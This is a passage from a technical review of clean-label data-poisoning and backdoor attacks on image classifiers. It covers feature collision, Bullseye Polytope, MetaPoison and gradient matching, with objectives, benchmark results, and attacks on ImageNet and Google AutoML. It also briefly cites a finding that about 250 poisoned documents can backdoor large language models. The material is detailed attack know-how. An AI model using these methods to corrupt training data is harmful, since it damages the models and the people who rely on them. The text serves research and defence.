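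The overlay also makes it harder to explain why the attack works. Each poison contains a faint copy of the target with the wrong label, so the attack partly resembles the crude method of adding the mislabelled target to the training set. The overlay alone was not enough in a test on one airplane, but a single case is weak evidence for separating the overlay's effect from that of the rest of the attack.

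### Does the boundary rotate or does the target move?

The difference between the two mechanisms can be written as a sum. Let $w$ be the last layer's weights for the intended class minus those for the true class, and let $b$ be the corresponding difference in constants. The network prefers the intended class when $w\cdot f(t)+b$ is positive. If training changes $w$, $b$ and $f$ to $w'$, $b'$ and $f'$, this score changes by

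$$\underbrace{(w'-w)\cdot f(t)+(b'-b)}_{\text{boundary moves}}\;+\;\underbrace{w'\cdot\big(f'(t)-f(t)\big)}_{\text{target moves}} .$$

With a frozen extractor the last term is zero. When all layers train, both parts can contribute. Shafahi and colleagues measured the following in their two experiments:

| | Frozen extractor | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Network and images | InceptionV3, ImageNet dogs and fish | Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 |
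| Poisons per attack | 1 | 50 with a 30% overlay |
| Last layer's starting weights | Random | Pretrained |
| Turn of the boundary | 23 degrees on average | A fraction of a degree |
| Target's features | Unchanged | Moved to the intended class |
| Success rate | 100% | About 60% for birds as dogs |

The boundary moved by very different amounts in the two experiments, but the differences in set-up would produce some of that gap even if the mechanism were the same. In the frozen experiment, the last layer started from random weights. If the clean and poisoned runs started from different random weights, that alone explains part of the 23-degree turn. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last layer started with a good boundary and trained for a tenth as many epochs, with a learning rate more than 500 times smaller, so the boundary was unlikely to turn far.

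*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) plots a gradient-matching attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and concludes that the attack moved the decision boundary. The paper's fine-tuning experiments left the extractor free to change, as Shafahi and colleagues had done, but gave the network a new last layer. So attacks on fully trained networks probably don't always leave the boundary nearly stationary. Whether it moves may depend on the attack and on whether the victim keeps the old last layer.

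The two mechanisms can produce the same classifications. In the extended example, changing the first feature to $x_1-x_2$ and leaving the boundary fixed classifies every image as the old features would with the boundary turned by 45 degrees. The mechanisms differ in where the change is stored and what information the network can use to make it. The last layer alone could not have used $x_3$ to tell the poison from the target, because the frozen extractor did not pass $x_3$ on.

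### Which layers change

Shafahi and colleagues also said that the network corrects the flaw in its shallow layers, those nearest the pixels. This was an inference, because their plots show only the extractor's final output. A change in any layer below the last could have moved the points in the same way.

Huang and colleagues offer the closest look inside a network fooled by a targeted clean-label attack. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from scratch with 50 poisons made by their own method, which does not rely on feature collision. At the start, the features of the target's own class and the intended class were mixed. Training separated the two classes over 200 epochs, but the target drifted steadily from its own class to the intended one. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the target itself moves, here in a network that had no pretrained features to corrupt.

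They then plotted the finished network's features layer by layer. In the early layers, where the clean classes were still poorly separated, the poisons lay among images of the target's true class. The poisons and the target joined the intended class only in the final layer of the feature extractor. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the poisons had adopted high-level features of the target, although they also wrote that the poisons resembled it at every level, down to edges and patches of colour.

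These plots are some evidence against the claim about shallow layers, but they do not refute it. They show at which layer an image's features fall on the correct or incorrect side, and a small change in an early layer might become visible only after later layers amplify it. They also come from one successful attack and use the same kind of two-dimensional projection. A more direct test would restore the original layers of a fine-tuned victim model one at a time and see when the target returns to its own class.

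*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) also supports the idea that effective poisons resemble the target's class at several depths. It describes each image by the mean and variance of its features at many layers of a ResNet-18. De Gaspari and colleagues altered pictures of ships to attack pictures of frogs, using feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Poisons that worked overlapped almost exactly with clean frogs on this measure, while failed ones tended to resemble ordinary ships. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that poisons survive full retraining better when their features surround the target's in several layers at once. But De Gaspari and colleagues kept the extractor frozen and added up the differences across layers, so their result locates poisons before retraining but doesn't show which layers would change.

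Most of the recent layer-by-layer research concerns backdoors. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives a similar division mathematically. In its simplified model, a network that can learn new features develops a detector for the trigger, a purely linear network cannot, and a network with frozen random features loses the detector as the number of dimensions grows. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* plots the final features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Images with the trigger look no different from their own class in pixel space, but in feature space they cluster near the average of the target class. The poisoned images were mislabeled, so this movement is less surprising than it would be in a clean-label attack.

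*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) included a clean-label backdoor in its tests. In almost every case, the gap between clean and triggered images was widest in one of three neighbouring layers, which suggests that feature changes can be concentrated at a particular depth. These changes may also be faint. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tried three ways of identifying a clean-label backdoor's target class from the trained network, and in each the backdoor's trace stayed within normal variation.

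*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the layer-by-layer comparison of backdoored models to newer architectures and to TinyImageNet. There seems to be no comparable analysis of targeted clean-label poisoning in a network trained on the full ImageNet contest data. The attack works at that scale, as Geiping and colleagues showed by altering photographs of labradors to make a ResNet-18 misclassify an otter. It is still unknown whether the otter's features moved or the decision boundary did.

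## What happened when the attacks were tested under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the set-up, to support their complaint about inconsistent tests. They reproduced four clean-label attacks in roughly their original settings, changed those settings one at a time, and then ran these four attacks and two newer ones on a shared benchmark.

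### How the original experiments differed

The four attacks were feature collision, Convex Polytope, and two backdoors. The clean-label backdoor makes training images harder to recognise and then adds a small patch to them. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives an image the features of a patched one without showing the patch.

The original papers on feature collision and Convex Polytope tested the attacks only on networks whose weights were updated with Adam, although most people trained image networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Neither paper used augmentation, the random crops and flips that people routinely apply to training images. The perturbation bounds also differed. On CIFAR-10, the smallest bound tried was 25.5 for Convex Polytope, 16 for the hidden-trigger backdoor and 8 for the clean-label backdoor, while feature collision had no hard bound. Zhu and colleagues therefore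 compared Convex Polytope with feature collision under different bounds.

The original experiments were also small. Shafahi and colleagues ran 30 trials per experiment and Zhu and colleagues ran 50, mostly with one fixed pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their experiments, and for each trial they randomly chose a pretrained network, a target image, an intended class and the base images. A success rate $p$ measured over $N$ trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points for 30 trials and 5 points for 100.

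The pair of classes had only a modest effect on success in these tests, although the paper that reported them described the effect as strong. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on its original pair, frogs and airplanes, and in 92% on random pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded in 83% on its original pair and 88% on random pairs, a gap that could be due to chance. Neither attack did better on its original pair, so the original choice of classes had not inflated either result.

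### Changing one condition at a time

All the reproduced experiments used CIFAR-10. Feature collision used 50 overlaid poisons, and the victim fine-tuned a small AlexNet. Convex Polytope used five poisons among 500 images and a frozen ResNet-18. The clean-label backdoor used 500 poisons and a network trained from scratch, and the hidden-trigger backdoor used 800 poisons and a frozen AlexNet. The table gives success rates as percentages.

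| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced baseline | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation, with Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Augmentation, with SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (as baseline) | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
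| Victim design unknown to attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (as baseline) | 2 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

For Convex Polytope with SGD and augmentation, the paper gives a success rate of 19.09% in the main text and 12% in an appendix. The table uses 12% because 100 trials can produce only whole percentages.

Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Their results support this for Convex Polytope, which dropped from 37% to 12% when SGD replaced Adam. Feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam, so its decline came from augmentation or the pixel rescaling that accompanied it. The hidden-trigger baseline already used both SGD and rescaling, so augmentation caused its fall from 69% to 11%. The clean-label backdoor probably weakened because its patch sat in one corner of the image, where a flip would move it and a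 crop could cut it off.

Augmentation and SGD also raised the small AlexNet's accuracy on clean test images from 74% to 86%. The original feature-collision experiments had therefore attacked a network that few people would have deployed.

The test with an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 was meant to be more realistic, because the baselines had reused pretraining images as the victim's new training data. The authors took the lower success rates as a sign that proper reuse of features may be safer. But for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, this test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, which had already cut their success rates to 4% and 18%. With the CIFAR-100 extractor, their success rates were no lower than that, at 16% and 25%, and Convex Polytope succeeded every time.

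Tests with a mirrored target image showed that the poisons were closely fitted to one photograph. The five-view version of Bullseye Polytope partly overcomes this weakness.

The backdoor attacks were also sensitive to the size and design of their patches. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded in 69% of trials with a patch 8 pixels wide and in 20% with one 3 pixels wide. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger backdoor's patch, shrunk to the size of its usual one.

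### Poisons that did not look clean

Some of the reproduced poisons would not have passed as ordinary photographs. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that feature collision made unrecognisable and an airplane that Convex Polytope covered in heavy noise. Such images no longer count as clean-label, so their success rate is not evidence that poisons get past human review. The study did not test whether they do.

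The tests with a bound of 8 help show which attacks needed large changes. Feature collision's success rate dropped to 7%, probably because the bound was too small for the 30% overlay it depended on. The clean-label backdoor's rate dropped to 10%. Convex Polytope still succeeded in 80% of trials, so its visible noise was mostly unnecessary, and a reviewer looking for noisy images could have missed the version with less noise. The hidden-trigger result is less clear because its baseline bound is 16 in the main text but 8 in an appendix, and the difference between 69% and 59% could be chance.

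### Why a percentage misleads

Most papers state the poison budget as a share of the training set. To test whether the share alone is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. The clean-label backdoor's stayed below 10% up to 20,000 images and then rose to 92%. Of the four attacks, Convex Polytope was the strongest on the smallest set and the weakest on the largest, while the clean-label backdoor went from weakest to strongest.

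Each attack in that experiment used its own network and training method. A repeat of the experiment therefore used the same set-up for every attack, a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100. The rates were lower and again followed no common trend.

Counting poisons instead of using percentages does not solve the problem for targeted attacks, because the same number of poisons succeeds less often in a larger training set. In the single set-up, 250 feature-collision poisons succeeded in 93% of trials when the whole training set had 2,500 images, but in only 14% when it had 25,000. For Convex Polytope, the rates were 49% and 2%. This fits the earlier evidence that clean images near the target can keep it in its own class, since a larger training set usually contains more of them.

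Backdoors seem to depend more on the number of poisons than on their share of the training data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that 300 poisons worked about equally well on image-caption models trained on 50,000 examples and on 3 million, though 75 poisons became less effective above a million. In a much larger experiment on language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. A plausible reason is that clean data almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to contradict the poisons.

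A poisoning budget given as a share of the whole dataset also doesn't show how much of one class the attacker must control. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 0.4% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which came to 520 images, or 40% of the intended class.

Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated how many images an attacker could realistically supply by searching Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and checking where the first 100 results came from. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class, so the researchers regarded 10% of a class as a large poisoning budget.

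### Scores on the shared benchmark

The benchmark fixed the perturbation bound at 8 and used the same randomly chosen targets and base images for every attack. In its frozen tests, the victim reused an extractor pretrained on other classes. The attacker had 25 poisons among 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 250 poisons on TinyImageNet. In the tests from scratch, the attacker had 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 250 on TinyImageNet. "Known" means that the attacker had the victim's extractor, and "unknown" means that the victim used a different network design from the attacker's. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

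| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, known | CIFAR-10, frozen, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen, known | TinyImageNet, frozen, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
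| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

An appendix to the paper lists different CIFAR-10 scores for the frozen tests, but the scores on the benchmark's website, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, match those in the main text and this table.

The lowest scores may not be due to poisoning. The frozen CIFAR-10 victims misclassified 20% to 25% of clean test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, an unpoisoned network would put a random target in the intended class 2% to 3% of the time.

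Bullseye Polytope did much better than the other attacks when the attacker had the victim's feature extractor, but it lost nearly all of that advantage when the victim used a different architecture. When victims were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching clearly worked, with a 26% success rate. Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate from scratch on TinyImageNet was therefore unexpected, though it rests on 25 trials. Class size may explain the result. The 250 TinyImageNet poisons made up half of the 500 training images in their class, while the 500 CIFAR-10 poisons made up a tenth of theirs, even though the TinyImageNet poisons were a smaller share of the whole dataset.

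### What an adapted attack could do

The benchmark tested fixed attacks, mostly as their designers had published them. A low score therefore shows that one version failed in one setting, and a real attacker who expected that setting could change the method. In an additional experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, using several surrogate models instead of one raised the success rate of feature-collision attacks against models of unknown design from 17% to 69%, with 250 poisons among 2,500 images. Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 5% to 37%. The team left attacks designed to evade automated detection to future research.

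More recently, Yang and colleagues compared older clean-label backdoors with a new one of their own on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, seven of the older attacks kept to the bound of 16. Five of those succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the best reached 57.68%, while the new attack reached 83.76%. Yang and colleagues had an interest in the older attacks doing badly, and they chose demanding budgets. On CIFAR-10, for example, they allowed 20 poisons, whereas the clean-label backdoor's 86% baseline had used 500. Even so, a curator who had tested a dataset's defences with only the weaker of the older attacks would have badly underestimated the new one.

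The benchmark's scores also average over easy and hard targets. Xu and colleagues tried gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes with each of the nine possible wrong classes, running each combination eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in every run for 58.67% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44%. In their frozen test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the easiest targets and 49.8% of the hardest, while feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the easiest and 1.2% of the hardest.

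Gradient matching succeeded in 70% of attempts on ten easy targets when the attacker altered 0.1% of the training images. It succeeded about as often on ten hard targets, in 72.5% of attempts, when the attacker altered 5% of the images, or 50 times as many. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, which gives a cautious estimate of an attack's strength. The easiest targets matter more to someone defending a dataset, because an attacker who can choose among several photographs will probably choose an easy one.

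## Poisoning ImageNet models trained from scratch

When a victim trains every layer from random weights, the attacker has no fixed feature extractor to exploit. Geiping and colleagues claimed the first targeted attack to work in this setting on the full ImageNet contest data. Their method, gradient matching, needs much less computation than its predecessor, MetaPoison, which Huang and four colleagues had published a few months earlier. All five also worked on gradient matching.

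### MetaPoison and its cost

Tracing a pixel's effect through a victim's whole training run is impractical, so Huang and colleagues traced it through only two steps. They started from the weights $\theta_0$ of a surrogate and took two ordinary training steps of size $\alpha$ on a dataset $X$ that contained the poisons:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_1).$$

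They then calculated how the poisons' pixels affected the attacker's loss at $\theta_2$, changed the pixels to lower it, and repeated the process. Poisons fitted to one network failed on others, so the researchers averaged the results over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and regularly restarted these networks from new random weights.

Two training steps on the poisons are not enough to make a network misclassify the target. In one CIFAR-10 test, where altered frog images targeted an airplane, the attacker's loss two steps ahead fell from about 9 to about 4, but it needed to fall below zero for the surrogates to misclassify the airplane on average. Networks trained to the end on these poisons still often misclassified it, which suggests that many small effects add up over a training run.

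MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack shown to work on deep networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts at a poison budget of 1%, depending on the network and the classes.

The drawback was the amount of computation required. Each look-ahead involves clean images as well as poisons, so it takes about as much computation as an epoch of training. Geiping and colleagues put the total at about 8,900 epochs, more than 200 times the 40 epochs they used to train each of their own victim models. Huang and colleagues could make 500 CIFAR-10 poisons in about six GPU-hours, but Geiping and colleagues estimated that making poisons for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet would take over 500 GPU-days.

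### Matching gradients

Each training step moves a network's weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which has one number per weight and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, training on it would push the weights towards the desired error. Gradient matching alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target.

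In the notation of the two-level problem, the mislabelled target's gradient $g_t$ and the combined gradient $g_p$ of the $P$ poisons are

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big),$$

and the attacker looks for pixel changes within the bound ε that minimise

$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

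The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed at those of a surrogate trained on clean data.

The method takes little compute because it needs only one surrogate, never updates the surrogate's weights, and processes only the images it alters. Geiping and colleagues used public ImageNet networks as surrogates and made their poisons in less than four GPU-hours.

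For a small example, suppose a network has only two weights, the mislabelled target's gradient is $(1,0)$ and the poisons' combined gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$. Both have length 1, so the cosine is 0.6 and $\mathcal B$ is 0.4. A training step of size 0.1 on the poisons changes the weights by $(-0.06,-0.08)$. The attacker's loss then changes by about

$$1\times(-0.06)+0\times(-0.08)=-0.06 .$$

A step on the mislabelled target itself would have lowered it by about 0.1. The correctly labelled poisons achieve 60% of that effect. These figures are approximate because the gradient changes along the step.

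The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. Geiping and colleagues chose it because those lengths vary too much during training for poisons to match them at every stage. When they required the lengths to match as well, the attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%, although it rose on very narrow networks.

Without the pixel bound, the best single poison would be the target image itself, mislabelled. Gradient matching therefore approximates this crude attack, and the pixel bound limits how closely it can do so.

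Random crops and flips, which had weakened older attacks, are weak protection on their own against an attacker who expects them. On CIFAR-10, a basic version of this attack fell from a 100% success rate to 32.5% when the victim applied these augmentations. The rate recovered to 91.25% when the attackers applied similar changes to the poisons while designing them.

### Proposition 1 and its gap

Geiping and colleagues also asked when ordinary training on the poisoned data will lower the attacker's loss. Let $\mathcal L$ be the training loss over the whole dataset and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the attacker's loss. At step $k$, the victim takes a step of size $\alpha_k$, and the gradients of the two losses are at an angle $\gamma_k$. The constant $M$ limits how quickly the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. Their Proposition 1 states that the attacker's loss falls at step $k$ if,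 for some fixed $\beta<1$,

$$\alpha_k M<\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_k)\|}.$$

The paper's main text prints the last fraction upside down, so the form here follows the proof in the appendix. The condition rules out steps so long that the curvature of the attacker's loss would cancel the gain. In the two-weight example, if the poisons were the whole dataset and $M$ were 1, any step shorter than 0.6 would satisfy the condition.

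The proposition adds that if the cosine also stays above some positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. The loss itself may still be too high for the network to misclassify the target. The proof also assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset and is about as long as the condition allows.

A larger gap lies between the alignment that the proposition assumes and the alignment that the attack produces. The proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training set, almost all of which is clean, while the attack aligns only the poisons' gradient. Suppose one training image in a thousand is a poison with gradient $(0.6,0.8)$, and the clean images' average gradient has $c$ as its first number. The first number of the overall average is then

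$$0.999\,c+0.0006 .$$

The attacker's loss falls only if this number is positive, so the clean images would cancel the poisons' effect if they opposed it even slightly, with $c$ below about $-0.0006$.

The attack also aligns the poisons' gradient at only one set of weights, those of the finished surrogate. The victim starts from random weights and, in the ImageNet experiments, goes through about 400,000 updates. The proposition does not guarantee that the alignment holds at the weights the victim passes through during training.

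Measurements suggest that poisoned images can keep pushing a network toward the attacker's label throughout training. Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data, and compared the gradient of each training batch with the gradient for the target image under the attacker's label. The two gradients were positively aligned in both networks early on. The average alignment then turned negative in the clean network but stayed positive in the poisoned one. These averages cover whole epochs, and many batches contained one poison or none. The poisons may have more influence late in training, because images that the network has already fitted contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

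### Results on ImageNet

For the ImageNet tests, Geiping and colleagues randomly chose ten target photographs and an intended class for each. The first was the otter that the network was supposed to classify as a labrador. Other targets included a burrito to be classified as a plunger, a king snake as a hyena, and a flat-coated retriever as an alp.

With a poisoning budget of 0.05% and a perturbation bound of 8, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. According to the appendix, each ImageNet case used one trained victim model, compared with eight on CIFAR-10. The 80% therefore represents eight successes in ten trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%.

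The eight successes are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even a clean network that misclassified 30% of photographs and spread its errors evenly over the other 999 classes would put a given target in the intended class only about once in 3,000 attempts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the attack can work on ImageNet, but weak evidence of how often it works.

Ten targets is also a small sample because some photographs are much easier to poison than others. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on VGG-13, an older network design, trained on CIFAR-10. For one intended class, the attack succeeded in about 9% of attempts on the targets that clean networks classified most consistently, and in every attempt on those they classified least consistently. Ten other ImageNet photographs could have given a noticeably different average.

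Geiping and colleagues report in their main text that the attack also worked on MobileNet-v2 and ResNet-50, while their appendix lists the other ImageNet networks as ResNet-34, MobileNet-v2 and VGG-16. These tests used a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16. In further tests under the same limits, poisons designed on one architecture could fool networks of another.

An attacker may not get every poison into the victim's dataset, so Geiping and colleagues tested the attack after randomly removing part of the victim's ImageNet training data. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed. When the surrogate had also trained on only part of the data, the attack succeeded in four and three of five runs, respectively. However, the removed data included both clean images and poisons, so the poisons' share stayed about the same. A victim who collected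 all of the clean images but only some of the poisons would probably be harder to fool.

Huang and colleagues had found something similar with MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, where 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 designed as a complete set. So MetaPoison, at least, does not depend on the victim using every poison.

### How much of a class does the attacker need?

Gradient matching takes all its poisons from the intended class, so the budget matters most as a share of that class. The table gives this share for the smallest and largest ImageNet classes, which have 732 and 1,300 images.

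| Budget | Altered images | Share of the smallest class | Share of the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 128 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 641 | 88% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,281 | More than the class contains | 99% |

So the result at 0.05% required control of at least about half of one class, and perhaps most of it. At 0.1%, the smaller classes would not have enough images.

The same percentages cover a much smaller share of a class on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 images. A budget of 0.1% equals 1% of a class, and a budget of 1% equals 10%. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on CIFAR-10 dogs at both budgets. At 1%, it succeeded in over 96% of attempts on both easy and hard targets. At 0.1%, it succeeded in about 66% of attempts on easy targets and 26% on hard ones.

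Schwarzschild and colleagues noted that an attacker who altered 10% of one ImageNet class, which they considered a large amount for data collected from the web, would control only 0.01% of the dataset. The 80% result required five times as many poisoned images, or half a class. An outsider who uploads pictures and waits for a dataset builder to collect them would struggle to poison that many, but an insider with access to the files could do so easily.

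In a balanced dataset of 1,000 classes, a single class can supply at most 0.1% of the data. Drawing poisons from several classes would avoid this limit, so Huang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. They altered 10% of the images in each of the ten classes so that a bird would be classified as whichever wrong class they chose. This worked in 40% to 50% of attempts, but altering the same share of ImageNet would mean changing about 128,000 images.

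### Google Cloud AutoML

Both groups also attacked Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the network or the training method. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons designed on a small ResNet. Their attack succeeded more than 15% of the time across 20 trained models when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet for the otter and labrador case and trained five models on it. They had designed the poisons on a ResNet-18 and raised the perturbation bound to 32, four times the bound in the 80% result. "Labrador" was among the five most likely classes for the otter in all five runs, but it was the top prediction, the usual criterion for success, in only one.

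They did not report how a model trained on clean data by the same service ranked "labrador" for this photograph. Both animals are furry and often brown, so finding "labrador" in the top five is weaker evidence than a wrong top prediction.

Because the service limited uploads, Geiping and colleagues uploaded at most 950 images per class. A poison budget of 0.1% of the original dataset is 1,281 images, so nearly every labrador image the service trained on must have been a poison. The test therefore shows that poisons can affect an unknown commercial system under conditions that strongly favour the attacker.

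### Do the older objectives fail from scratch?

To test whether gradient matching itself was responsible for the success, Geiping and colleagues replaced only the objective in their procedure. They used ten target cases on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%, trained eight victim models from scratch for each case, and ran the complete MetaPoison method for comparison. The figures are success rates in per cent.

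| Method | Six-layer network, bound of 32 | ResNet-18, bound of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25 | 90 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75 | 3.75 |
| Feature collision | 52.5 | 1.25 |
| MetaPoison | 35 | 42.5 |

MetaPoison's figure for the six-layer network uses a pixel bound of 16, because the attack did worse at 32. On ResNet-18, one of the two objectives based on feature collision succeeded in 3 of 80 attempts and the other in 1 of 80. Geiping and colleagues concluded that these objectives work against training from scratch only on the shallower network, although the looser pixel bound used for that network probably helped too.

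Gradient matching scored lower in the benchmark tests. For poisons designed on a ResNet-18 with a bound of 8, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured success rates of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark with surrogates of all three architectures and reached 49%, 38% and 35%. The VGG11 score was therefore low mostly because the attacker had no similar surrogate.

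On TinyImageNet, however, gradient matching succeeded in 8 of 25 trials on models trained from scratch and Bullseye Polytope in 11 of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues later tested both attacks on a VGG-16 with a budget of 0.05%. Depending on the targets and the intended class, gradient matching succeeded in 25% to 94% of attempts and Bullseye Polytope in 34% to 75%.

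Controlling a large part of the class cannot fully explain Bullseye Polytope's success there, because Xu and colleagues altered only 50 of the class's 500 images. The network's design may matter more, since neither the six-layer network nor VGG-16 has the shortcut connections between layers that define a ResNet. The claim that collision-based attacks fail against networks trained from scratch holds for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 but not for every deep network.

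### Poisons that do not collide with the target

Gradient matching does not require any single poison to have the target's features. This is easiest to see in the last layer. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the surrogate assigns to class $c$, and let $q_c$ be 1 if $c$ is the image's label and 0 otherwise. With the usual training loss, the gradient for the weights $w_c$ is

$$\big(p_c(x)-q_c\big)\,f(x).$$

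If the surrogate confidently classifies the target $t$ correctly, labelling $t$ as the intended class gives a gradient close to $f(t)$ for the true class's weights and $-f(t)$ for the intended class's weights. The poisons can reproduce this gradient if the surrogate misclassifies them as the target's true class and a weighted sum of their features points in the same direction as $f(t)$. Bullseye Polytope has a similar condition, which places the target at the average of the poisons' features. But gradient matching also includes the weights of every earlier layer, so it accounts for how training will change the features.

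Geiping and colleagues checked where the poisons ended up in the feature space of a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The poisons were about as far from the target and from the centre of their own class as clean images were. They did not collide with the target, and outlier filters did little better than random guessing.

This plot shows the poisons only after the victim had trained on them. Training had probably moved their features towards the rest of their labelled class, as it did with the single frog poison in the fine-tuning experiment. The plot is therefore compatible with De Gaspari and colleagues' finding that successful gradient-matching poisons resembled the target's class, because they measured this on a feature extractor that had not trained on the poisons.

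Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that collision is unnecessary. They plotted five MetaPoison images on the same kind of two-dimensional chart that Shafahi and colleagues used, before and after a victim fine-tuned all its layers. Even before fine-tuning, the poisons lay away from the target and outside the target's class. After fine-tuning, the target had crossed the decision boundary. Points that are clearly separate on such a chart must also be separate in the full feature space.

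In these fine-tuning tests, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons and no overlay, whereas feature collision had needed 50 poisons with a 30% overlay to reach about 60%. These feature plots all come from CIFAR-10, so they do not show whether poisons on ImageNet behave the same way.

### Later research

Xu and colleagues have since used the mislabelled target's gradient to estimate how hard a photograph is to poison, without running an attack. They start from a clean network's weights $\theta$ and find the smallest single step along that gradient that makes the network output the intended class:

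$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ F(x^t,\theta-\eta\,g_t)\ \text{predicts}\ y^{\mathrm{adv}}\}.$$

Xu and colleagues tested the calculation on CIFAR-10 by comparing the easiest and hardest intended classes for each of the ten classes. In eight of them, the average $\delta$ was smaller for the easiest intended class than for the hardest, as expected. The calculation needs only the network's weights, so a researcher could apply it to public ImageNet models and choose a more informative set of targets than ten random photographs.

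Researchers have also used gradient matching in backdoor attacks, including one that Yang and colleagues list among the methods that optimise their poisons. Yang and colleagues' own backdoor calculates its pattern from a formula, with no surrogate and no access to the training data, though its ImageNet test covered only 100 classes. No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the targeted attack on the full ImageNet contest data, perhaps because each trial requires training another network from scratch.

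## Backdoors whose trigger never appears in the training data

Geiping and colleagues' attack fools a network on one chosen photograph, whereas a backdoor works on many images, including ones taken after training. In the simplest backdoor, the attacker pastes a small patch onto training images and mislabels them, so a person checking the data can spot both the patch and the wrong labels. Clean-label backdoors avoid the wrong labels, and a few also keep the patch out of the training data.

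### Why the images have to be hard to learn

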